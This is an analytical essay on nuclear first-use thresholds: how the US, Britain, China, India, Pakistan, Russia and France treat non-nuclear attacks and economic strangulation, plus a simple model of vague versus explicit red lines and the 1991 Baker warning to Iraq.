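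On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee that he did not plan a formal posture review. He called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal review of nuclear strategy, and Colby has said the public will not see it. On 5 August, the day Colby described the review's direction at a conference in Omaha, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

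It is unclear which policy has stayed the same. Biden's 2022 review is the most recent formal one, but Colby's praise suggests that he is working from the 2018 text, and the NPT Briefing Book prints a summary of the 2018 review beside the 2025 strategy. The difference matters most to non-nuclear states, because only the 2022 text gives them a promise without a reservation. It matters less to Russia and China, which face possible American first use under either text. It could still affect whether a cyberattack on the power grid might count as grounds for first use, because only the 2018 review mentions infrastructure.

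The current review is mostly about smaller nuclear weapons for regional wars. Liang (2026) notes in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that Colby and Correll gave little indication of whether such weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one. Colby co-wrote a 2022 report that recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. Some other American analysts favour such strikes to stop an invasion of Taiwan, which would be a large conventional attack, not a new kind of threat. Some of the review's results may still become public, because the government must send Congress a summary of any new guidance on nuclear use 60 days before it takes effect.

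### Britain and "emerging technologies"

Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, unless they are in material breach of their non-proliferation obligations. For years it reserved the right to review that promise if chemical or biological weapons became a greater threat. The *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy*, published by Boris Johnson's government in 2021, added "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to the threats that could prompt a review.

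In its Strategic Defence Review of 2025, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book, Keir Starmer's Labour government repeated the clause, which an earlier government had written, and stated that nuclear policy "remains unchanged".

Neither government has said which technologies it means. BASIC, a British disarmament think tank, suggested long-range precision missiles or drone swarms, and thought ministers were probably being vague on purpose. Tom Plant, then a director at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), did not think the clause covered cyberattacks on their own, because cyber had already "pretty substantially emerged". He told CNBC, in remarks reproduced in RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons*, that he took the clause as a marker for risks that might come from several technologies combined.

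"Comparable impact" is a loose measure because chemical and biological weapons differ so much. The nerve agent that Russian agents brought to Salisbury in 2018 killed one person, while an engineered plague might kill millions. A drone swarm could easily match a single chemical attack, if that is the government's standard, but very few emerging technologies come close if the standard is a plague.

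The British clause also refers to a "future threat", so a new weapon still in development could be enough for Britain to review its promise, even if nobody has attacked. Withdrawing the promise would not by itself permit a nuclear strike. Under the 2025 review, Britain would still use nuclear weapons only in an extreme case, to defend itself or a NATO ally.

### A promise that Russia and China never had

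CNBC reported in its headline on Plant's remarks that Britain had changed its policy so that it could use nuclear weapons in response to emerging technologies. The policy did not change for Russia, China or any other nuclear-armed state, because Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons had only ever protected non-nuclear states.

Suppose that Brazil and Russia each built the same swarm of a million armed drones. Britain would have to withdraw its promise before using nuclear weapons against Brazil, and the 2021 clause gives it grounds to do so. The promise doesn't cover Russia, so Britain could already have answered a Russian drone attack with nuclear weapons in 2020, but only in extreme circumstances of self-defence. The 2021 clause did not change that threshold.

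The American reservation of 2018 works in the same way, but the review also contains the separate statement about "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which concerns the threshold for nuclear use. That statement does not exempt nuclear-armed rivals, and the Pentagon discusses Russian and Chinese non-nuclear attacks at length elsewhere in the review. American policy on a Chinese cyberattack is therefore in that statement rather than in the reservation.

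BASIC published two articles that differ on how much the British change mattered. One doubted that it made much practical difference, because Britain could already revisit its promise. The other treated it as expanding the threats that might bring a nuclear response. The first view is closer to the text, since reviewing a promise falls far short of carrying out a strike. The second is somewhat plausible as a reading of official thinking, because ministers probably wouldn't mention emerging technologies here unless they thought nuclear weapons might help deter threats from them.

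### China's pledge

China's declared policy makes no exception for new weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (April 2026) repeated the no-first-use pledge in almost the same words as the 2019 defence white paper. The government made the same commitment in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, published in English by China Daily.

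The ministry also describes when China would launch. If the country comes under nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raises the alert level. If China "suffers a nuclear attack", it strikes back. This sequence includes neither a conventional invasion nor a new non-nuclear weapon, however destructive. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states is unconditional too. China proposed a treaty against first use to the other nuclear powers in a 1994 draft and again in a 2024 working paper.

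*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that Chinese documents consistently repeat the doctrine. They have recently begun to add that the nuclear forces help to safeguard global strategic stability. This purpose is broader than deterring nuclear attacks on China, but it does not loosen the condition for using the weapons.

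The hardest case for China's no-first-use pledge is a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces. Some Chinese officials have insisted in private that they would consider a conventional attack on those forces to be a nuclear attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*. On that view, China could respond with nuclear weapons and still say it had not used them first. The article notes that China's official policy contained no such exception, and it still contains none. But the author doubted that the unconditional pledge was credible in every situation.

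The doubt is reasonable because a Chinese leader who watched American conventional missiles destroy one silo after another would have to decide whether to keep the pledge and risk losing the ability to retaliate. The United States could also force that choice by mistake. China's rocket force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, and its DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so an American strike aimed at conventional launchers could destroy nuclear ones.

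However, the private remarks are weak evidence of what China would do. The officials are anonymous, and they spoke before China's large nuclear build-up, which has made its forces harder to destroy with conventional weapons. They may also have wanted to deter American planners from attacking Chinese missile bases, which an unwritten exception can do without changing the public pledge. The remarks are even weaker evidence of how China would respond to a cyberattack on its launch systems, because the officials were talking about conventional attacks.

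American officials worry more about what China could do with a bigger arsenal. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that China's growing range of nuclear options might let it adopt strategies that include "limited nuclear first use". The department did not report any change in China's no-first-use pledge.

### India's exception

India published its doctrine in a short press release on 4 January 2003. The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. The doctrine makes an exception for a "major attack" with biological or chemical weapons on India or on Indian forces anywhere, after which India "will retain the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons".

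India's doctrine would allow it to use nuclear weapons if Pakistani forces attacked Indian troops with nerve gas, even if those troops had crossed into Pakistan and Pakistan had used no nuclear weapons. The press release does not define a "major" attack. It states that retaliation for a nuclear strike will be "massive" but does not specify the scale of a response to a chemical or biological attack.

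Some Indian analysts think the exception contradicts the pledge. IDSA's *India's Response to CBW attack*, from a defence think tank in New Delhi, points out how far apart the two clauses are in the text. Strictly speaking, the critics are right, because a nuclear reply to nerve gas is first use. Kulkarni, in *India's Nuclear Doctrine*, reports the usual defence of the exception, that nuclear weapons exist to deter attacks that threaten the country and its people, and that states with chemical or biological weapons may have links to terrorists. Her article also considers extending the exception to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

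India has not adopted this argument, which could justify adding any weapon that threatens the country and its people, including a sufficiently destructive cyberweapon. Its exception names only biological and chemical weapons, which existed long before 2003, and has no equivalent of the British phrase about emerging technologies.

Senior politicians have questioned India's no-first-use pledge itself. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party promised in its 2014 election manifesto to revise the nuclear doctrine. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out at the time that the pledge was the party's own, announced by its prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee after the 1998 nuclear tests. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked publicly why India should bind itself, and his ministry said this was his personal opinion. Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said in 2019 that India had kept to no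 first use so far but that its future policy would depend on circumstances.

None of them changed India's 2003 nuclear doctrine. Their remarks make its no-first-use pledge less reassuring to Pakistan, but none of them cited new non-nuclear weapons as the reason for abandoning it.

### Do these clauses deter anyone?

The main argument for leaving the clauses open is that a government cannot list weapons that nobody has invented yet. And if it promised to use nuclear weapons only against nuclear attacks, an enemy might conclude that it could spread an engineered virus and face nothing worse than conventional bombing. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary in 2018, used this argument to defend that year's review and called the new wording "stabilizing", according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). Selva added that an attack on infrastructure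 could be catastrophic without any nuclear explosion.

Critics object that the policy then threatens nuclear retaliation for attacks where few people would believe the threat. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* calls even the 2022 policy "broad and ambiguous". It is hard to imagine an American president killing a hundred thousand people because hackers had cut off the electricity in Texas. An adversary who dismissed that threat might also doubt more serious ones. Some scholars add that a president could feel forced to carry out a threat he had meant as a bluff.

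In 2022 the Pentagon acknowledged that in some circumstances "the threat of a nuclear response may not be credible", and it suggested developing non-nuclear responses for them. The United States would also have to know whom to punish. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that adversaries must understand that the United States can identify them, which is easy after a missile launch but much harder after an epidemic.

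The scale of the harm therefore probably matters more than the novelty of the weapon. A nuclear threat against a government that had knowingly released a plague would be quite believable, even if the pathogen were new. The same threat would not be believable as a response to a month of power cuts, regardless of what the Pentagon had written beforehand.

Non-nuclear states complain instead that they gave up the right to build nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT, and that a promise the United States or Britain can revise alone is worth less to them than a binding one. A defender of the reservation could reply that either country would abandon an absolute promise after a biological attack that killed millions, and that admitting this in advance is more honest.

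Colby would make the nuclear response smaller to make the threat of it more credible. He wants options that are "rationally tied" to American interests in regional crises where American survival is not at stake, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Correll argues that a wider choice of weapons would also make adversaries less willing to use their own. Kimball and Liang reply, in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), that nobody can guarantee a nuclear exchange would stay limited once it began. They add that building such weapons without ruling out first use signals an intention to use them first.

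Smaller warheads would do little against the threats these clauses are meant to address. They are suited to fighting an invading army, whose troops, ships and supply depots can be targeted. After an attack with malware or an engineered virus, the only target may be a laboratory or an office building in the middle of a city, where even a small nuclear weapon would kill a great many people who had nothing to do with the attack.

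## Can economic or technological strangulation meet a threshold?

Among known thresholds, only Pakistan's includes economic pressure as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Russia treats attempts to isolate part of its territory as a risk to deter, and Chirac counted strategic supplies among the interests France must protect. An armed blockade could meet several states' thresholds, but sanctions and export controls could meet very few, and only if a leader read the wording loosely.

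### Pakistan's dependence on the Indus

Kidwai's third threshold is India's "economic strangling" of Pakistan. The usual examples, a naval blockade and a halt to the flow of the Indus, come from a footnote by Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, and it is unclear whether Kidwai suggested them. He gave no measure of strangulation, such as a fall in national income or a number of months without trade.

Pakistan is vulnerable to a loss of river water. The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960, gives it the three western rivers of the Indus system, but all three flow through Indian-held territory first. According to CSIS's *Can India Cut Off Pakistan's Indus River Lifeline?*, nine in ten Pakistanis live in the Indus basin, and the rivers water more than 90 per cent of the country's crops. Pakistan's reservoirs in the basin can hold less than a tenth of a year's flow, enough to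 cover a complete stoppage for about a month.

India can't stop the flow completely, though. The western rivers carry more than 170 cubic kilometres of water a year into Pakistan, and the treaty lets India store about 4.4, or roughly nine days' average flow. Hydroelectric dams can hold water back only for a while, because they have to release it to generate power. India would have to build new dams and canals to divert the rivers, which would take years. CSIS adds that India could do some harm sooner by emptying and refilling its reservoirs during the sowing season or by withholding flood warnings.

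### Pakistan's warnings after April 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism", as quoted in Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

Pakistan's National Security Committee, chaired by the prime minister, replied on 24 April. It called water a "Vital National Interest" and warned that Pakistan would consider any attempt to stop or divert its share an "Act of War" and respond "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power" (Press Information Department, 2025). The threat of war applied only if India interfered with the water. The committee responded to the suspension itself much more mildly, by halting trade, closing a border post and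 barring Indian airlines from Pakistani airspace.

The Wire, an Indian news site, took "complete spectrum" as a pointed reference to nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, since Pakistan calls its policy full-spectrum deterrence, but the committee did not mention nuclear weapons, while other officials did. Hanif Abbasi, the railways minister, said that Pakistan's 130 warheads were "not for show" and that India should prepare for full-scale war if it blocked the water, according to Free Press Journal's *'130 Nukes Hidden, Aimed At You'*. Pakistan's ambassador to Russia, Muhammad Khalid Jamali, went further, saying that Pakistan would answer any attempt to stop or divert the water "with full force, including nuclear", as The Tribune reports, though he also urged both countries to de-escalate.

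Neither Abbasi nor Jamali can order a launch. The prime minister heads the body that decides on nuclear use, so his committee's statement carries more weight than theirs, but it is much vaguer. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, is sceptical of such signals in general. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, he writes that both countries' nuclear manipulation often consists of "rhetorical noise" meant to heighten the sense of risk, and does not rely on raising alert levels.

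*Pakistan's First-Use Nuclear Policy in Conflicts with India* (2025), a JURIST commentary, predicts that Pakistan would probably use a tactical nuclear weapon if India closed the rivers. It is hard to see what the target would be. Pakistan built its tactical nuclear missile, Nasr, to stop advancing troops, and closing a dam involves none. A nuclear attack on the dam would send a flood, and probably radioactive water, downstream into Pakistan. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, made a more believable threat on 2 May 2025, when he warned of strikes on any structure built on the Indus. "Aggression is not just about firing cannons or bullets," he said, according to the Indian magazine Open. Pakistan could carry out such strikes with conventional missiles.

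Early in May, India flushed sediment from two dams on the Chenab, one of the western rivers, and the flow into Pakistan briefly fell. On the night of 6–7 May, India launched missile, air and drone strikes on Pakistan. Pakistan's National Security Committee called the strikes an "unlawful act of war" in a statement issued by the Press Information Department, but Pakistan fought back with conventional weapons only. Calling something an act of war therefore does not necessarily mean that Pakistani officials think it meets a nuclear threshold. Two days after the strikes, Pakistan's UN ambassador again used the phrase for cutting off the rivers, as reported in The National's *India cutting Pakistan's water would be 'act of war'* (2025).

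Nuclear talk resumed in August 2025, when Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, visited the United States. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Ploy* (Nayan, 2025), Munir threatened nuclear use against India and half of the world, apparently to win concessions over the treaty. Nayan, who writes for an Indian defence institute, thinks such threats no longer gain Pakistan much.

Since then Pakistan has relied heavily on legal arguments. On 31 August 2026 a Court of Arbitration in The Hague held that neither the treaty nor international law allows a unilateral suspension, ThePrint reports. India replied that it had never recognised the court and that the treaty would stay in abeyance, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). Pakistan took the ruling to the UN Security Council, where its deputy ambassador to the UN appealed in November to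 the UN Charter and the peaceful settlement of disputes, as Dunya News' *Pakistan rejects India's weaponization of water* (2026) reports.

The suspension has not really tested the economic threshold, because most of the water still flows. An opinion article in The Week, *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), calls the suspension more of a political signal than an immediate "hydraulic weapon". The test would come if India built large diversion works, which would take several years and be visible to Pakistan during construction.

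### Russia and isolated territory

In paragraph 15(g) of its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia lists attempts by an adversary to cut off part of the country, for example by closing "vital transport communications". Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania, is the obvious example. Crimea, which Russia claims and supplies partly by bridge, might also fit.

This is one of ten risks that Russia intends nuclear deterrence to neutralise. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's translation, these risks "can evolve into military threats", so isolating a region is still at least two steps from nuclear use. The risk would first have to become a threat of aggression, and then someone would have to meet Russia's conventional threshold, which requires an attack with weapons.

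In June 2022, Lithuania stopped trains from carrying some EU-sanctioned goods across its territory to Kaliningrad. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, promised an unspecified response that would seriously hurt Lithuania's population. In July the European Commission advised that rail transit could continue within limits, and the dispute faded. Lithuania's restrictions would fit 15(g), which Russia added two years later, but they would not meet the conventional threshold, because Lithuania used no weapons. If NATO warships closed the sea route to Kaliningrad and fired on Russian ships, Moscow would have a much better case that the threshold had been met.

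Russia's disputes over oil tankers have involved armed force on a small scale. In May 2025, when Estonia's navy tried to stop a tanker bound for a Russian port, Russia sent a fighter jet, which briefly entered Estonian airspace. A lasting effort to close the Baltic to Russian oil exports might isolate a region, though stopping one ship would hardly do so.

Vladimir Putin has linked sanctions to nuclear weapons more directly. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert, citing Western economic sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. Neither was a condition for nuclear use under the policy then in force. A week later he said the sanctions were akin to a declaration of war. Western governments went on to impose far heavier sanctions, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The alert is therefore good evidence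 that a leader may use nuclear signals to protest against sanctions, but it does little to show that he would go to nuclear war over them.

### France's strategic supplies

Chirac's 2006 speech sets fewer limits than Russia's policy on the kinds of pressure that could prompt a nuclear response. He left open a nuclear response to "blackmail" against France's strategic supplies, and blackmail need not involve weapons. An oil cutoff by a hostile government demanding a political concession might qualify if the president found the harm unbearable.

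French specialists disagreed about what Chirac meant. Dominique Moïsi, of the think tank Ifri, told the Carnegie Endowment that strategic supplies meant oil and that Chirac was thinking "quite clearly of Iran", which was then in a dispute with Western governments over its nuclear programme. Tertrais said that advisers prepare such speeches months ahead, so this one could not have been a direct response to current events. The dispute with Iran was already several years old, so both may be right. The speech supports a broader reading than Iran alone, because Chirac also named the sharing of raw materials and natural resources as a new source of instability.

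He did not specify which supplies were strategic, so a later president could in principle include advanced chips or the minerals needed to make them. But Hollande left supplies out of his list of core interests in 2015, and the defence ministry now limits nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence. A chip shortage would be very hard to present as such a circumstance.

### Export controls and sovereignty

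Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese leaders treat these restrictions as part of a hostile campaign. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. His government has responded with economic measures, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and later restricting its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need.

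Russia comes close to calling technology restrictions a threat to sovereignty in its 2017 economic security strategy. The strategy lists limits on access to modern technology among the main threats to economic security, which it defines partly as protection of the country's "economic sovereignty". Russia's nuclear policy is a separate document, and the ten risks it lists do not include being denied technology.

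In December 2017 the UN Security Council cut North Korea's fuel imports and banned sales to it of industrial machinery and electrical equipment. North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the resolution an infringement of sovereignty, an "act of war" and the equivalent of a complete economic blockade. It promised to strengthen the country's nuclear deterrent in response, but did not threaten to use nuclear weapons over the sanctions. In March 2013 the ministry had threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack a few hours before a Security Council vote on sanctions. The timing suggests a connection, but the ministry's stated reason was that the United States was about to start a nuclear war.

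None of these Chinese or Russian complaints about technology includes a nuclear threat. A future threat is still possible, since Russia's nuclear threshold also uses the word "sovereignty". But that threshold requires an attack with weapons as well, so calling a chip ban a threat to sovereignty would meet only part of it.

### A blockade is aggression, an embargo is not

To guide the Security Council, the UN General Assembly defined aggression in December 1974 as the use of armed force by one state against another. Its list of examples includes a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces, but not sanctions or export controls. The list is not exhaustive, and the Security Council can add to it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had proposed a category of "economic aggression" for economic pressure that violated a state's sovereignty and threatened the basis of its economic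 life, but the General Assembly did not include it in the 1974 definition.

India would therefore commit aggression under the definition if its navy blockaded Karachi, but not if it diverted a river with dams and canals, even if the diversion killed more people. Lithuania's restrictions on trains would not count as aggression either. The definition is a useful check on the claim that economic pressure is an attack, but it does not determine when nuclear use is lawful, and nuclear states are free to set different thresholds.

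| Text | Blockade enforced by arms | Sanctions or export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kidwai's list | Yes, if India strangles the economy | Possibly, but only if India imposes them |
| Russia's 2024 policy | Possibly, if weapons are used and the threat is critical | No, on an ordinary reading |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Possibly, under several conditions | Only under the fifth, if they cause a catastrophic crisis |
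| Chirac's 2006 speech | Yes, if the harm is unbearable | Possibly, as "blackmail" |
| China's pledge | No | No |

Russia's condition on actions "affecting" its nuclear infrastructure is a possible exception to the table, because those actions need not involve weapons. Moscow could argue that a chip embargo was slowly disabling its early-warning computers. That would stretch the wording a long way, since refusing to sell parts for a system does not usually count as an action against it.

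The states with the loosest nuclear doctrines are mostly not the main targets of chip controls. Pakistan's list of nuclear thresholds concerns only India, which does not control the world's supply of advanced chips. France is an American ally. China is the main target, and it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The remaining case is North Korea, which has lived under severe sanctions for years.

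### Why slow harm is a poor fit

A nuclear threat of last resort is most believable when a state is about to lose everything and has no other way to prevent it. Economic strangulation rarely puts a state in that position. An embargo that costs a country one per cent of its income this year may cost it two per cent next year, and the government would have to decide at what point the losses justify killing millions of people. At no point is nuclear war obviously better than waiting another month, during which the government can smuggle goods, find substitutes, negotiate or use conventional force.

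A nuclear strike would not directly end the shortage either. It might frighten an enemy into lifting a blockade, but it can't produce chips or refill a canal. The attacker would probably also face a wider embargo and nuclear retaliation.

Gradual economic pressure can create a deadline for war if the victim expects its military options to disappear. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japan's leaders watched their reserves shrink and concluded that they had to fight soon or become too weak to fight at all. They attacked in December. The comparison with nuclear first use is limited, however, because Japan went to war partly to replace the lost oil by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and nuclear weapons cannot seize territory. Japan also did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

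Strangulation is more likely to matter in a war that has already begun. Khan, the Pakistani scholar whose simulation games Tasleem cites, names economic strangulation among the thresholds that India would probably cross in a "limited" conventional war. If Indian ships were blockading Karachi while Indian troops were in Punjab, Pakistan's leaders could judge the two together. But India and Pakistan have shown some restraint even in war. Tasleem notes that in 1965 and 1971 they chose not to attack each other's irrigation dams and industrial complexes, which some scholars take as a tacit understanding of how vulnerable both countries were.

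## Is a vague threshold better than an explicit one?

A vague threshold can make an adversary stop sooner than an explicit one would, but only if the adversary believes the threat. If the threat is doubtful, a clear threshold works better. Governments can also be vague about either the threshold or the punishment. France leaves the threshold undefined, while the United States told Iraq in 1991 exactly what it must not do but was vague about the punishment.

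### Why leave the line open?

A government that states its limit tells the adversary how far it can safely go. If Pakistan announced that it would use nuclear weapons once India had advanced 60 km, Indian planners could design an offensive that stopped at 55 km. This is why Pakistan gives no figures. Russia is also deliberately vague about its response. Its 2024 policy lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

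Vagueness also leaves the speaker free to decide later. At a news conference in February 1991, President George H. W. Bush refused to say how he would answer an Iraqi chemical attack, leaving it "to a very fuzzy interpretation". According to *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000), Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this policy.

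The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a different use for uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". A president who threatened to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory might not be believed, because the war would destroy his own country too. He could instead do something that creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls.

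History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) used this idea to model the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and their results suggest that the two sides came very close to disaster.

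Schelling's argument gives little support to vague declarations, though. Leaders create the risk of accidental war mostly by what they do with their forces. If Pakistan moved its Nasr launchers to the front, war could break out by accident even if Pakistan had published exact thresholds.

### Why draw a red line?

Guzansky (2013) explains in *Thin Red Lines* that a red line works as a tripwire. A state defines a prohibited act and the retaliation to expect, so the adversary is less likely to cross the line by mistake.

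A clear threat may also be easier to believe. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home. He called this loss "audience costs" and thought democratic leaders faced more of it than dictators. An adversary who knows that a president would lose support by backing down has more reason to take the threat seriously. A president should lose less support by abandoning a vague threat, because he can claim that he meant something else.

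Not everyone thinks backing down is so damaging. HuffPost (2013) contrasts Schelling, who thought a reputation for resolve was among the few things worth fighting over, with Daryl Press, who thinks threats are credible because of power, not past behaviour. Some red lines have also been backed by troops. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* gives the examples of Berlin during the Cold War and the Korean demilitarised zone, where American troops stood in the way, so an attack would have brought an immediate American military response whatever the president had said.

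### A worked example

A simple model shows when each approach works. A challenger chooses how far to push, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everything it wants), and gains x by pushing to level x. If it crosses the defender's threshold, it expects to lose K, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that the defender will inflict it. For example, if nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10, K is 5 when the challenger thinks the chance of retaliation is one in two, and 0.5 when it thinks the chance is one in twenty. The challenger pushes only once and wants the best result on average.

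Suppose the defender announces a threshold of 0.6. The challenger can stop just below the threshold and gain almost 0.6. If it crosses, it does best by going all the way to 1, because the penalty K is the same however far it goes, and it ends up with 1 − K.

- With K = 5, crossing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the challenger stops just below 0.6.
- With K = 0.5, crossing gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is still less than 0.6, so the challenger stops at the same place.

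Now suppose the defender keeps the threshold secret, and the challenger thinks it could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1 with equal chance. The average is still 0.6. Pushing as far as 0.2 is safe. Beyond that, the chance of having crossed the threshold is (x − 0.2)/0.8, so the challenger's expected result is:

x − K(x − 0.2)/0.8

Each further push of 0.1 raises the chance of having crossed by 0.125.

- With K = 5, a further 0.1 adds 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 to the expected loss. That is far more than it gains, so the challenger stops at 0.2.
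- With K = 0.5, a further 0.1 adds only 0.0625 to the expected loss. Every push is worth making, so the challenger goes all the way to 1 and expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which beats the 0.2 it could have had safely.

| Expected loss K | Known threshold of 0.6 | Threshold anywhere from 0.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stops just below 0.6 | Stops at 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Stops just below 0.6 | Goes to 1 |
| 0.3 | Goes to 1 | Goes to 1 |

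The known line holds if K is above 0.4, but the vague one holds only if K is above 0.8. A challenger who crosses a known line faces the whole penalty at once. A vague line spreads the penalty over a range, so each small advance adds only a little risk, and a challenger who doubts the threat will accept that risk.

Vagueness therefore helps only when the adversary believes the threat. An invader can easily believe that a state would use nuclear weapons to avoid being destroyed, so a vague threshold may keep it well short of that point. Few adversaries would believe in a nuclear response to an attack that caused a month of power cuts, and a vague threshold would probably not deter them. This is a problem for the United States, which has been deliberately vague about which non-nuclear attacks count as "strategic".

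Two of the model's assumptions also favor vagueness. The first is that the challenger knows the range in which the line could fall. If the challenger wrongly thinks the line is between 0.6 and 1, then with K = 5 it stops at 0.6. If the real line is at 0.4, the challenger has unknowingly crossed it, and the result could be a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The second assumption is that K is the same for both kinds of threat. If Fearon is right, a leader is less likely to carry out a vague threat, so K should be lower for the vague line.

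### Baker's warning to Iraq

Supporters of calculated ambiguity often cite the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 9 January 1991, days before an American-led coalition went to war to free Kuwait, US Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter from President Bush to Saddam Hussein, which the White House published in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (Fitzwater, 1991). Bush warned Iraq not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil installations, or support terrorism against coalition members. He wrote that he wanted to remove any "uncertainty or ambiguity", but he described the punishment only as "a terrible price".

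Aziz refused to take the letter, but Baker also warned him in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would demand vengeance and the United States would remove the Iraqi regime. Baker did not mention nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might use them. This was a bluff, because Bush had decided in December not to use them even after a chemical attack.

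Iraq used no chemical or biological weapons during the war. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) reports that it fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads. But Sagan points out that Iraq did two of the three things Bush had said he would not tolerate. Iraqi forces set fire to oil fields across Kuwait, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

Some Iraqis said Baker's warning kept Saddam from using chemical weapons. Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, said that Saddam's advisers had told him the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Saad al-Bazzaz, an Iraqi insider, told Middle East Quarterly that Saddam held back because Aziz had passed on the warning. Sagan is suspicious of the Iraqi officials' accounts because Iraq gained sympathy by posing as the victim of nuclear threats, and Saddam looked better holding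 back to spare his people a nuclear attack than out of fear for his own position.

Iraqi records and recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion make Baker's warning look less important. *Iraq versus the United States* quotes Aziz telling colleagues in November 1990, two months before Geneva, that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". So at least some Iraqi leaders feared American nuclear weapons before Baker hinted at them. Days after the Geneva meeting, Saddam was making sure that his chemical and biological weapons were ready. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, conclude that he was saving them to deter a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad. Golov likewise thinks that American and Israeli deterrence mattered little, and that Saddam held back because his conditions for using the weapons never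 arose.

It's unclear whether Saddam understood the warning. According to Buch and Sagan, he told interrogators after his capture that he hadn't known Baker's threats were related to chemical weapons. But Baker said in 2010 that Saddam had recalled the substance of the warning under questioning, according to Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*.

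The threat to remove the regime was clearer, but it may not have worked either. David Palkki, a former deputy director of an American archive of captured Iraqi records, points out in his dissertation, *Deterring Saddam Hussein's Iraq*, that Baker repeatedly threatened to replace the regime if there was any war at all. Saddam therefore had little to gain by holding back his chemical weapons.

Fear of the American arsenal probably contributed to Iraq's restraint, but Baker's wording seems to have added little. Golov warns that the records are incomplete because Saddam had a committee erase documents about these weapons. Even so, the case supports calculated ambiguity much less than Baker believed.

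### The commitment trap

Sagan thinks that threatening nuclear retaliation for chemical and biological attacks may well deter some of them. But he objects that such threats also make nuclear war more likely when they fail, a problem he calls the commitment trap. If an enemy attacks anyway, the president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his own and the country's reputation, even if he would otherwise have chosen a conventional response.

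Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat halves the chance of an attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises fivefold, to 2.5 per cent.

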